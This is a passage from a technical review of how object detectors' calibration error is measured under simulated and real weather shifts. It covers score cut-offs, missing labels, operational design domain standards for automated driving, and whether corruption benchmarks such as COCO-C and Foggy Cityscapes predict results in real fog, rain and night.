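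The choice of score cut-off can change which calibration method has the lowest error. Kuzucu and colleagues plotted D-ECE against the cut-off for Deformable DETR with several calibration methods on clean COCO images. Cal-DETR had the lowest error only at the usual cut-off of 0.30. At every other cut-off, temperature scaling did much better, even though they had fitted it on images from Objects365.

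The same change can also raise one calibration measure and lower another. On COCO, moving from the 0.30 cut-off to the one with the lowest LRP raised the plain detector's D-ECE but lowered its LaECE from 13.2% to 12.1%. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to minimise D-ECE, D-ECE fell to 0.9% at the 0.30 cut-off, but LaECE rose to 16.3%.

These experiments used clean images. A fixed cut-off could have a similar effect under shift, because lower scores in fog would change which boxes pass. Oksuz and colleagues found that LRP was lowest at a cut-off of about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, which left each with about six boxes per COCO image. A shared cut-off of 0.30 therefore keeps many Faster R-CNN boxes that a cut-off of 0.70 would remove. If fog pushed the worst of these below 0.30, D-ECE could fall even though the remaining boxes were no better.

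Boxes with near-zero confidence could explain the tiny calibration errors of the YOLO models in the 2026 weather test, and the paper's other results give some support. The precision and recall that Mahin and colleagues report imply that YOLOv8m returned about 11.5 boxes per clear image and 3.8 per night image at whatever cut-off those figures used. Suppose that D-ECE instead covered a list of the same length for clear and night images, filled up with near-zero boxes, and that the error on the ordinary boxes stayed the same. D-ECE would then have fallen at night to a third of its clear-weather value, but it fell only from 2.0% to 1.4%. If dilution by near-zero boxes is the explanation, either the list also got shorter at night or the error on the ordinary boxes grew while the published figure shrank.

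The result for DETR suggests that the test didn't treat all designs alike. In its standard form, DETR returns 100 boxes per image, most of them background with low scores. Its precision and recall imply that about 24 boxes per clear image passed the cut-off, with a precision of 0.40. Even if all 24 had a score of 1, their error averaged over all 100 boxes would be only about 14%. The reported 44% is possible only if the calculation left out most of the low-scoring boxes, which it may not have done for YOLO.

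The YOLO models may still be better calibrated than the other two designs, even if the calculation also makes their calibration look better than it is. Knowing how many boxes were used to calculate each D-ECE would help to settle this.

### Detectors with room to improve

Among the uncalibrated detectors, every fall in calibration error of more than three points started from an error of 16% or more. A detector that is already well calibrated can't improve by that much, so a poorly trained baseline makes a large fall possible.

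The training experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues shows how much of a published error can come from the baseline. They gave Cal-DETR the same longer training on larger Cityscapes images as the plain Deformable DETR, and kept the other settings:

| Detector | D-ECE, COCO-style training | D-ECE, longer training on larger images |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Cal-DETR | 8.4% | 4.0% |

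With the short schedule, Cal-DETR looked much better calibrated than the plain detector, but after proper training, with a longer schedule and larger images, the plain detector was slightly better. Because the schedule and image size changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

An undertrained detector is a bad starting point for a test of shift, because its D-ECE of 13.8% could rise or fall by several points. But even when D-ECE is low, another measure of calibration error can fall under shift. The better-trained Deformable DETR still had a LaECE0 of 20.3% on clean Cityscapes, which fell in fog.

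### Objects the annotators missed

Objects that annotators overlook make a detector seem more overconfident than it is, and this happens on clear images as well as in fog.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* measured how common such omissions are. Experts reviewed 600 images from each of three datasets and all 500 Cityscapes validation images, and counted the visible objects without a label. The study also produced new labels, with three annotators marking objects in each image and at least 11 voting on the class of each box. It then scored detectors against the old labels and the new ones:

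| Dataset | Visible objects missing from the original labels | AP of Faster R-CNN, original → new labels |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 13.1% | 47.1 → 43.1 |
| PASCAL VOC | 18.6% | 61.2 → 55.6 |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 65.3 → 26.7 |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 35.9 → 41.0 |

The KITTI figure is so high partly because the reviewers also counted objects in regions that KITTI's annotators had marked to be ignored. New labels can raise or lower AP, because they turn some false alarms into correct boxes but also add objects that the detector missed.

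To assess calibration, the study measured the total variation distance between each detector's class probabilities and the annotators' votes. This distance is the amount of probability that must move to make the two distributions equal. For correctly located boxes on COCO, it ranged from 25% for Faster R-CNN to 75% for OWL-ViT. AP did not correlate with the distance across the models and datasets, so more accurate detectors were not generally closer to human judgement. The distance does not measure whether 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 are correct, and the comparison used ordinary images without simulated weather.

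Missing labels could also make D-ECE fall under shift when calibration hasn't improved. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.8 on clear images. Seventy match a label, 10 cover real but unlabelled objects, and 20 are wrong. The true precision is 0.8, so the detector is perfectly calibrated, but the measured precision is 0.7 and D-ECE is 0.10. In fog, the detector returns 60 boxes with the same score. Forty-six match a label, 2 cover unlabelled objects, and 12 are wrong. The true precision is still 0.8, but the measured precision is now 0.77, so D-ECE has fallen to 0.03.

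The example assumes that fog hides unlabelled objects more than labelled ones. This is plausible because *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* found that many unlabelled objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. On COCO, the number of missing labels fell from 16,219 to 2,685 when the count included only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the annotators clearly agreed on.

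The effect of missing labels could reach several points of D-ECE. If a detector with a true precision of 0.8 found Cityscapes' unlabelled objects as easily as its labelled ones, its measured precision would be about 0.71. Most detectors probably find the unlabelled objects less easily, which would make the effect smaller. The new labels cover the same COCO and Cityscapes validation images that COCO-C and Foggy Cityscapes are generated from, so researchers could measure the effect directly by scoring existing detections against both the old and new labels, on clean and corrupted images.

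### What a test has to report

Studies also differ in how they decide whether a box is correct. *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) describes the rule as a function that maps IoU to a degree of correctness. A step at 0.5 gives the usual D-ECE, and using the IoU itself gives a requirement like that of LaECE0. Some papers average D-ECE over several IoU thresholds, as COCO does for AP, but Kuzucu and colleagues advise against this. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.7. If its score is $s$, its error is $1-s$ at the first threshold and $s$ at the second, so the average is 0.5 regardless of the score.

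Strict IoU thresholds can also make less accurate detectors look better calibrated. On COCO, Conde and colleagues found that the largest YOLOv5 was much more accurate than the smallest but had a worse D-ECE at IoU thresholds of 0.65 and above. Small objects add to the problem, because moving a box sideways by 4 pixels reduces its IoU to 0.92 if it is 100 pixels wide but to 0.43 if it is 10 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, argues that IoU is the wrong basis for judging correctness when objects are that small.

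The number of bins varies too. Kuzucu and colleagues use 10 for D-ECE, Conde and colleagues use 15, and Küppers and colleagues use 20 for the version based on scores alone. Suppose half the boxes have a score of 0.62 and a precision of 0.42, and the other half have a score of 0.68 and a precision of 0.88. With 10 bins, both groups fall in the same bin, so their errors cancel and D-ECE is zero, but 20 bins separate the groups and give a D-ECE of 0.20. Popordanoska and colleagues avoid bins by comparing each box's score with the average correctness of other boxes, weighted towards those with similar scores.

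A reader can interpret a change in calibration error under shift only if the test also reports:

- recall or the number of missed objects at the operating threshold, along with AP or LRP
- the score cut-off, how the evaluator chose it, and how many boxes per image passed it on clean and on shifted images
- average score and precision separately, preferably for each bin, to show whether the detector is overconfident or underconfident and which of the two numbers moved
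- the number of labelled objects per image in each test set
- the IoU threshold and the number of bins
- the same figures for clean images, with the training schedule and the spread over several training runs
- the source of the labels, and the result on a relabelled sample if one exists

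## Which real operating conditions do the tests leave out?

Even a carefully reported calibration error applies only to the conditions in the test images. A developer of automated vehicles needs the error for the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, which are listed in its operational design domain (ODD). The test sets have large gaps in their coverage of that list. The simulated street scenes contain no rain, wet roads or darkness, and the sets of real photographs don't record how thick the fog was.

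### How an ODD is written down

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a standard set of categories for ODDs in BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), known as PAS 1883. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) built on it in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying the international standard. Both standards sort driving conditions into three groups:

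- Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels, street lights and roadworks. It includes the state of the road surface, which may be wet, icy, flooded or covered in snow.
- Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air (fog, dust, smoke), light, and the vehicle's radio and positioning links.
- Dynamic elements are the traffic, including its density and the kinds of road user in it, and the automated vehicle itself, whose speed is part of the ODD.

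BSI attaches units or thresholds to the conditions that matter most for a camera:

| Condition | Measure | Suggested categories |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light below 2.5, heavy from 7.6 to 50, cloudburst above 100 |
| Snow | Visibility | Light above 1 km, heavy below 500 m |
| Fog | Distance at which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength | – |
| Light | Lux | Day above 2,000, night below 1 |

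A developer who allows a broad condition in an operational design domain (ODD) allows everything under it. An ODD that lists "rainfall" without a limit includes cloudbursts, so a system that can handle only light rain needs an explicit limit of 2.5 mm/h. Limits can also depend on other conditions or on duration. In ISO 34503's examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain, and a developer may allow heavy rain for up to two minutes.

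ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will operate. No practical ODD describes all of these conditions, so the vehicle needs a safe way to stop or hand over when it meets something outside its ODD. ISO also requires developers to check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover.

### Conditions that trigger failures

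A vehicle can be dangerous even when none of its parts is broken. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of hazard (ISO, 2022). Its examples of causes include sensors that can't perceive the surroundings correctly and algorithms that aren't robust to changes in sensor input or the environment. ISO notes that these causes are especially relevant to machine learning.

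Developers have to identify a system's weaknesses and the triggering conditions that expose them. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a motorway.

A confidence score can be one link in such a chain. In the 2026 weather test, DETR's average score probably stayed near 0.8 at night, while its precision fell by half. Darkness would be the triggering condition, and the inflated score would be the faulty output of one component. The vehicle might brake hard if sensor fusion accepted a car that wasn't there, but the same score would do no harm if fusion rejected the detection because of the radar data. The standard therefore distinguishes a component's faulty output from dangerous behaviour by the whole vehicle.

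Triggering conditions can also come from the vehicle itself. ISO mentions the optical properties of the windscreen, a sensor blocked by ice, and a vibrating mounting.

According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* by ASAM, a standards association for vehicle testing, developers must provide evidence that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that its chance of meeting an unknown, unsafe scenario is low enough. A fixed list of test conditions can help with the known scenarios, but a good result on the list doesn't show how likely the vehicle is to meet something that isn't on it.

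### The test sets against the ODD

The ratings below are judgements based on how the makers of each dataset describe it. "Covers" means the dataset shows a typical form of the condition, and "partly" means it shows a simplified form or a narrow range. "Untagged" means some photographs may show the condition, but nobody has marked which ones, so a tester can't measure its effect.

| Condition | Cityscapes-C | Foggy Cityscapes | BDD100K | ACDC | DAWN |
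|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scenery* | | | | | |
| Road types and regions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Wet or snowy road surface | Omits | Omits | Covers | Covers | Covers |
| *Environment* | | | | | |
| Rain | Omits | Omits | Partly | Covers | Covers |
| Snow | Partly | Omits | Covers | Covers | Covers |
| Fog | Partly | Partly | Almost none | Covers | Covers |
| Severity in physical units | Omits | Covers | Omits | Omits | Omits |
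| Night | Omits | Omits | Covers | Covers | Untagged |
| Low sun or oncoming headlights | Omits | Omits | Partly | Partly | Untagged |
| Several conditions at once | Omits | Omits | Partly | Omits | Untagged |
| Water, dirt or ice on the lens | Partly | Omits | Untagged | Untagged | Untagged |
| *Moving objects* | | | | | |
| Traffic typical of the weather | Omits | Omits | Covers | Covers | Covers |
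| Animals and emergency vehicles as classes | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| How long conditions last | Omits | Omits | Partly | Omits | Omits |

COCO-C isn't in the table because most of its photographs don't show roads. They do include animals, which BSI counts among the road users in an ODD.

Foggy Cityscapes is the only one of these sets whose severity levels a developer can copy into an ODD. Its definition of visibility matches BSI's, so its three fog levels correspond to ODD limits of about 600, 300 and 150 metres.

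"Night" in the table means that an annotator or camera crew judged the photographs dark enough to count as night. BSI's limit of 1 lux is much stricter. Street lamps usually provide several lux, so most night photographs from cities would fall into BSI's middle category, low light. Unlit country roads, which are closer to BSI's definition, are probably scarce in ACDC because its makers drove mostly in cities.

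### What simulated weather omits

The simulated fog in COCO-C and Cityscapes-C does not depend on distance. In real fog, low confidence scores should occur mostly on small, distant objects, but the simulated fog can also lower the scores of large, close objects that a real camera would still see well.

Taylor and colleagues describe the fog in Foggy Cityscapes as homogeneous and limited to daytime. Real fog often drifts in banks, and a car may enter one within a second or two. At night, headlights and street lamps light parts of the fog, so its colour varies across the image.

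Foggy Cityscapes also adds its simulated fog to photos taken on clear days, when most drivers had their headlights off. Suppose an unlit headlamp has a brightness of 150 on a scale of 0 to 255, and 37% of its light gets through fog with a brightness of 220. The lamp's pixel becomes 0.37 × 150 + 0.63 × 220, or about 194, a pale grey close to the fog around it. A lit lamp ten times brighter than the brightest value the camera can record would still show as a white spot. Real cars in fog may therefore be easier to detect than simulated ones.

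Wet roads probably have the opposite effect. Reflections of lamps and cars can look like extra objects, and passing lorries throw up spray. The roads in Foggy Cityscapes are dry, so the simulation may be too hard in some ways and too easy in others.

Water on the lens or windscreen blurs parts of the image and distorts outlines. Michaelis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which simulated raindrops on the windscreen reduced the performance of a detector trained on KITTI. The Michaelis benchmark includes frost, but its main score excludes spatter, which imitates splashes on a lens.

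The tests also apply corruptions one at a time, while a storm brings rain, poor light, wet roads and dirty glass together. BSI tells developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. Testing every pair of the 15 corruptions at every combination of severities would take 105 × 25 = 2,625 versions of each image, 35 times the present 75. A small sample of realistic pairs, such as darkness with motion blur, would take far fewer. Pairs need their own tests because nobody can work out their results from the single-corruption results.

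### The camera's own response

The corruption software alters finished images, but a real camera adjusts to the scene before the image is finished. In poor light it lengthens the exposure, amplifies the signal, and uses software to smooth out noise and adjust contrast.

A longer exposure causes more motion blur. When a car turns at 20 degrees per second, the scene moves across the image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels at about 700 pixels per second. A 2-millisecond exposure smears the scene by 1.4 pixels, and a 20-millisecond exposure smears it by 14 pixels, which is more than the width of many distant pedestrians.

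Darkness also makes images noisier relative to their brightness, because the number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight varies by about 100, or 1%. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 photons and varies by about 10, or 10%. Darkening a daytime photograph in software leaves the noise at 1%, so the result has less noise than a photograph taken in the dark.

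Noise, blur and low contrast are separate rows in the benchmark's results, but a camera at night can produce all of them at once, in proportions that depend on its settings. Two cameras on the same dark road could therefore give the same detector quite different images. A developer who wants the detector's calibration error on a particular vehicle would have to simulate the loss of light and then apply that vehicle's camera processing.

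### Traffic that doesn't react to the weather

A simulated foggy street has the same cars and pedestrians as the clear-day scene. In actual bad weather, some people stay home or take the car instead of walking. Those who go out may wear hoods and carry umbrellas that hide their outlines.

The object counts that Mahin and colleagues give for their test images show how much the mix can differ:

| Test images | Cars per image | People per 100 cars | Trucks per 100 cars |
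|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (BDD100K) | 11.1 | 11 | 6 |
| Fog (ACDC) | 4.4 | 11 | 19 |
| Rain (ACDC) | 4.3 | 25 | 8 |
| Snow (ACDC) | 4.8 | 33 | 7 |
| Night (ACDC) | 4.1 | 41 | 1 |

Some of these differences come from the roads, not the weather. But vehicles encounter fog more often in some places than in others, so their detectors have to handle differences in roads and weather together.

A change in the mix of object classes can change a detector's overall precision, even if its precision on each class stays the same. Suppose that 75% of a detector's car boxes and 50% of its person boxes are correct in all conditions. With 11 person boxes for every 100 car boxes, the overall precision is 0.73. With 41, it is 0.68. A detector that scored every box at 0.70 would go from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Foggy Cityscapes and Cityscapes-C can't show this effect because their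 traffic is the same in every condition.

### Labels from the clear day

Simulated fog images also keep the labels of the clear images they were made from. At a visibility of 150 metres, less than 2% of the light from a car 200 metres away reaches the camera. If the car differed from its background by 100 brightness levels in the clear image, it differs by about 2 in the foggy one. Neither a person nor a detector could reliably spot it, but the evaluation still counts a miss.

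These impossible objects make the loss of AP look larger than what a better detector could avoid. They also raise measures that penalise misses directly, such as the global calibration scores proposed by Conde and colleagues. They have a smaller effect on D-ECE, in the opposite direction. If a detector guesses that a row of parked cars continues into the fog and its box happens to match a hidden car, the evaluator counts the guess as correct.

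Real photographs tend to have the opposite problem, missing labels. ACDC's annotators could use clear images of the same place to label buildings and road signs, but a car that drove past in the fog isn't in a photograph from another day. For moving objects, they had only the foggy images and the surrounding video, so some barely visible cars probably have no label.

Fog simulation software already computes what share of each object's light reaches the camera, so an evaluator could easily ignore objects below a chosen share, or report results with and without them. The choice should depend on what the test is for. A planner needs information about pedestrians even when fog hides them completely, but a fair comparison of detectors should leave out objects that no detector could find.

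### Weather lasts

Rain or fog often lasts for minutes or hours. Taylor and colleagues point out that the images a vehicle captures during that time are not a random draw from a mixed test set. Their guarantee for the miss rate assumes a random draw.

Errors on successive frames are also correlated, because conditions persist from one frame to the next. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed about a third of objects at night. If frames were independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in ten successive frames would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. But if the detector misses a pedestrian because of a dark coat against a dark wall, the next nine frames will look nearly the same, and the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten could be close to one in three.

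False alarms persist for the same reason. Suppose a detector gives a reflection on a wet road a score of 0.6 in five successive frames, and 60% of such boxes are correct. A tracker that starts from even odds and treats the frames as independent evidence raises the odds of 1.5 to the fifth power and gets 7.6, a probability of 0.88. If all five frames show the same reflection, the last four add almost no evidence and the probability should stay near 0.6. The combined score is then far too high, even though each frame's score is calibrated.

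Most of the test sets can't reveal this, because they don't label successive frames. Spacing the images out makes a test set more varied, but even well-spaced images from a single foggy morning share the same fog. If the errors on $n$ images have an average correlation of $\rho$, the images carry as much information about the average error as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A hundred images with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. The correlation between ACDC images is unknown and is probably much lower, but its foggy images all come from several days of driving, so they may represent only a few different fogs.

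### Why an average hides a rare condition

D-ECE weights every box equally, so a condition that supplies few boxes has little influence on the total. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 100 of them foggy. The detector returns 10 boxes for each clear image and 4 for each foggy one:

| Images | Boxes | Average score | Precision | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.020 |
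| Foggy | 400 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| All | 99,400 | 0.80 | 0.779 | 0.021 |

The error in fog is 15 times as large as in clear weather, but it raises the total error by only a tenth of a percentage point. If the detector were slightly underconfident in clear weather, with a precision of 0.82, the opposite errors would partly cancel. Including fog would then lower the total from 0.020 to 0.019, so calibration would appear to improve.

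An average over boxes gives most of the weight to ordinary weather, but a driver on a foggy morning gets the 30% error for the whole journey. BSI treats all the attributes in an operational design domain (ODD) as equally important, however often they occur.

Testing rare conditions also takes many more images than an ordinary test set provides. BDD100K's validation set has 13 foggy images, which might yield about 50 boxes. Even if the errors on those boxes were independent, the measured precision would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Dividing the boxes into score bins would leave even fewer for each estimate.

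Pooling weather conditions can hide the effect of fog even when fog is common. Taylor and colleagues repeated their DAWN experiment on 200 random splits. The single threshold for all weather exceeded the miss budget in fog in 98% of the splits, although more than a quarter of the usable images were foggy.

### The case for simulated tests

A simulated test shows the same scene with and without the shift. The cars, pedestrians, camera angle and labels are identical, so any change in a score must come from the altered pixels. Real photographs rarely allow this comparison. In the test by Mahin and colleagues, for example, the foggy scenes were also emptier.

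Simulated fog also lets the tester control the severity. A developer could measure the calibration error at the three visibility levels of Foggy Cityscapes, look for the visibility at which it becomes unacceptable, and use that as a first estimate of the limit of the operational design domain (ODD). ISO asks for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, and a tester can cross the boundary in small steps by varying the simulated fog on a single street.

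Synthetic corruption also saves labelling time. COCO-C turns 5,000 labelled photographs into 375,000 without any new labelling. Labelling ACDC took about 13,000 hours, though boxes would have taken less time than its pixel labels.

Simulation also lets testers check how a car responds to dangerous situations, such as children stepping into the road in thick fog, without putting anyone at risk. ISO 21448 lists simulation and the deliberate injection of triggering conditions as ways to check a system, alongside test tracks and long-term driving.

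Michaelis and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every condition on the road, so a detector that holds up under many distortions absent from its training is more likely to handle an unforeseen one. They don't present their corruptions as copies of the weather, and on that view the variety of corruptions matters more than the lack of rain in the benchmark. This argument depends on corruption results carrying over to real weather, which only tests on real images can establish. It also applies more directly to accuracy than to calibration.

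## Do results on simulated shifts predict results on real ones?

Models tend to rank in about the same order on simulated corruptions as on real photographs, but the simulations are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. There is hardly any evidence on calibration. The closest comparison is on semantic segmentation (giving every pixel a class), where simulated rain greatly increased calibration error while real rain slightly reduced it.

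A simulated test can rank detectors correctly but get the size or direction of a change wrong. Suppose three detectors score 50, 45 and 40 AP in clear weather, 30, 25 and 20 in simulated fog, and 44, 39 and 34 in real fog. The simulation puts them in the right order, and the correlation between simulated and real scores is 1. But the best detector loses 40% of its AP in simulated fog and only 12% in real fog. Its D-ECE could also rise in the simulation and fall in real fog. A developer choosing between detectors needs only the order, but one setting an operating threshold or a visibility limit also needs the size and direction of the change.

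### Ranking the models

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues claimed that detectors that perform better on their synthetic corruptions are also more robust to real rain, snow and fog. They checked this on two test sets that they labeled as natural distortions, but only one of them, BDD100K, has real weather. The fog in the other, Foggy Cityscapes, is simulated.

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classification models and found little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic corruptions to natural shifts. The main exception they reported was training on larger and more varied data. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that larger models and artificial data augmentation did help on some real shifts. However, they found no single method that consistently improved robustness across types of shift, as Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of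 satellite imagery.

Taori and colleagues asked whether a model does better under shift than its clean accuracy would predict. This is a harder test than comparing raw scores, which will correlate between simulated and real images even if the simulation adds no information, because good models tend to do well on every test set.

The largest comparison in driving scenes uses raw scores. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored them on the 15 synthetic corruptions at severity 3 and on the real photographs of ACDC. They measured accuracy by mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes. The correlations across models were:

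| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average over all corruptions is a reliable proxy for real conditions, but that fog or brightness alone is not. The brightness result is the least informative because that corruption makes images brighter, so its weak match with darkness doesn't show how well simulated darkness would work.

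The low correlation for fog also has a wide margin of error. With the 26 combinations of design and backbone that the study lists as trained on Cityscapes, a measured correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true one from about 0 to 0.65. For frost, the measured 0.68 is compatible with about 0.4 to 0.85. These ranges overlap, so simulated frost may not be a better stand-in for real fog than simulated fog is. Many of the models share a backbone, so the margins are probably even wider.

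*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real shifts, and adds 61 object detectors. But it tests the detectors only on synthetic corruptions, so its evidence for the claim comes from segmentation. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) evaluates detectors on both synthetic corruptions (COCO-C) and natural shifts (COCO-O).

For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched the internet for pictures of COCO's 80 classes in six settings: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The resulting dataset, also called COCO-O, has 6,782 images with 26,624 labelled boxes. The researchers avoided software corruption because it can't easily change an object's pose or shape and leaves artefacts that natural images don't have.

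Five detector designs appear in both Michaelis and colleagues' COCO-C results and the COCO-O results, which allows a small check of the ranking. All values are AP. The clean values come from the COCO-O paper, and the detectors in the two papers come from different training runs.

| Detector (backbone) | Clean COCO | COCO-C | COCO-O, all six settings | COCO-O, weather only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNeXt-101) | 41.2 | 22.3 | 20.0 | 31.6 |
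| Cascade R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 40.3 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 27.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 39.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 30.3 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 37.4 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 25.1 |
| RetinaNet (ResNet-50) | 36.5 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 25.9 |

The top three detectors rank in the same order on COCO-C and COCO-O. Only the order of the bottom two differs, and they are within half a point of each other on COCO-C. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 beats Cascade R-CNN on both benchmarks, although Cascade R-CNN is better on clean images, so the synthetic test correctly predicted a change of order that clean accuracy would have missed. Both papers attribute this change to the backbone mattering more than the later stages.

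Agreement was worse for transformers. On Cor-COCO, Deformable DETR and FCOS kept almost the same share of their clean accuracy. On COCO-O, where the measure is the stricter COCO AP, Deformable DETR kept 42% and FCOS 46%. Mao and colleagues adjust for clean accuracy with a measure called effective robustness,

$$\text{ER} = \text{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45\times\text{AP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

where 0.45 is the slope of a line they fitted to 11 classic detectors. DETR scores 42.0 on COCO and should therefore score about 18.9 on COCO-O, but it reaches only 17.1, an effective robustness of −1.8. Deformable DETR has −1.5 and FCOS +0.25. Nothing in the Cor-COCO results gave warning of this weakness, which Mao and colleagues leave unexplained.

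A remedy that works on synthetic corruptions can also help on real shifts. Adding training images restyled as paintings improved results on Cityscapes-C. It also raised Faster R-CNN's score on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4, while lowering its score on clean images by 0.7 points. COCO-O contains paintings and drawings, so this training may help more there than on other real shifts.

### The size of the accuracy loss

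According to Mao and colleagues' figures, Faster R-CNN loses 49.8% of its AP on COCO-C and 55.7% on COCO-O. The COCO-O figure is an average over very different settings, with the detector scoring 9.8 AP on sketches and 25.1 on weather photographs. On weather photographs alone it loses 33%, much less than on COCO-C.

Those 961 weather photographs mix rain, snow and fog, and nobody measured how severe the conditions were. People also tend to share pictures where the subject is still visible. So although the smaller loss shows that a developer could not have predicted the 33% figure from the COCO-C result, it doesn't show that simulated weather is too harsh.

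The visual difference between a test set and the training data is no better a predictor of accuracy loss. Mao and colleagues measured this difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by a neural network's internal features. COCO-C is the closest to its clean images, with a distance of 41. OOD-CV, a set of real photographs, has a distance of 91, but a detector loses only 26.6% of its accuracy on it, about half the loss on COCO-C.

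Driving simulators build the whole scene in software instead of altering a photograph. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used the CARLA simulator to generate *SHIFT*, a dataset of 2.5 million labelled frames with varied cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic. They trained YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN on clear daytime images, once from *SHIFT* and once from BDD100K, which contains real driving images, and tested each detector on the other conditions in the same dataset. The ranking of the detectors and the general trend across conditions were compatible between the two datasets.

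The sizes were not. For one segmentation network, DRN-D, Sun and colleagues give the mean IoU on their own simulator, on real photographs, and on VIPER, an older dataset taken from a video game:

| Dataset | Clear day | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT (simulated) | 83.6 | 54.6 (−35%) | 42.8 (−49%) |
| VIPER (simulated) | 59.3 | 53.0 (−11%) | 55.1 (−7%) |
| BDD100K (real) | 47.9 | 37.6 (−22%) | 20.6 (−57%) |

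SHIFT comes closer than VIPER to the real loss at night. In rain, the two simulators are off by about the same amount, one too high and the other too low. Without the real results in the last row, a developer could not tell which simulator to trust.

Simulated night looks much too hard for a detector, although it looks a little too easy for a segmentation network. Faster R-CNN's AP in SHIFT falls from 46.9 by day to 15.4 at night, a loss of 67%, while the Faster R-CNN that Michaelis and colleagues trained on real BDD100K images lost 28% between day and night. The two tests differ in training and image selection, and SHIFT has more tiny objects, with 41% of its boxes under 15 pixels against 31% in BDD100K. Even so, a correction worked out on one task can't simply be applied to the other.

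### Training on simulated fog

Another way to judge a simulation is to train a detector on it. If simulated fog changed images the way real fog does, a detector trained on it should do better in real fog than one that wasn't.

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that its two detectors trained only on simulated fog did slightly worse on real foggy photographs than a detector trained only on clear images. The study suggests that the simulated images contain artefacts, some caused by errors in the estimated distances.

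Other studies found that training with simulated conditions can improve detection in real ones. Michaelis and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Volk and colleagues in which adding simulated rain to the training images improved detection in real rain. When Sun and colleagues added 5,000 simulated frames to clear daytime training images from BDD100K, the detector's AP on the other real conditions rose from 26.5 to 27.4, but with 10,000 frames it fell to 25.4.

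Simulating the camera realistically seems to matter, as does simulating the weather realistically. *SynFog* (2024) trains a network to remove fog from an image before it goes to a detector. When the simulated training images included sensor noise, detection improved from 69.5 to 71.5 mAP on real images from Foggy Zurich and from 54.7 to 55.5 on Seeing Through Fog, another real set. These gains are small and have no error bars.

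All of this is indirect evidence about testing, because even if training on poorly simulated fog doesn't help a detector, a test on the same images can still rank detectors correctly.

### Calibration

Almost all the comparisons above measure only accuracy. COCO-O has results for more than 100 detectors, all in mAP, and the segmentation correlations are for mean IoU and two other accuracy measures. Only Sun and colleagues also measure calibration in both simulated and real weather, and they do it for segmentation. Each pixel has a class and a confidence score, so the expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over score bins, as in D-ECE but with every pixel counted. In per cent, the errors for the plain network were:

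| Condition | SHIFT (simulated) | BDD100K (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Cloudy | 32.6 | 23.2 |
| Overcast | 14.2 | 9.9 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 9.7 |
| Rain | 64.3 | 7.7 |
| Dawn or dusk | 43.7 | 10.6 |
| Night | 64.7 | 48.6 |

Calibration worsens at night and under cloud in both datasets. In fog, however, the error rises by 45 points in the simulator and stays flat on real images, and in rain it rises by 61 points in the simulator and falls by 2 on real images. Sun and colleagues read these results as confirmation that calibration worsens under shift in both datasets, but the real images don't show this for fog or rain. Across the six shifted conditions, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.03, so knowing which simulated conditions were worst for calibration would have been almost no help in guessing which real ones were.

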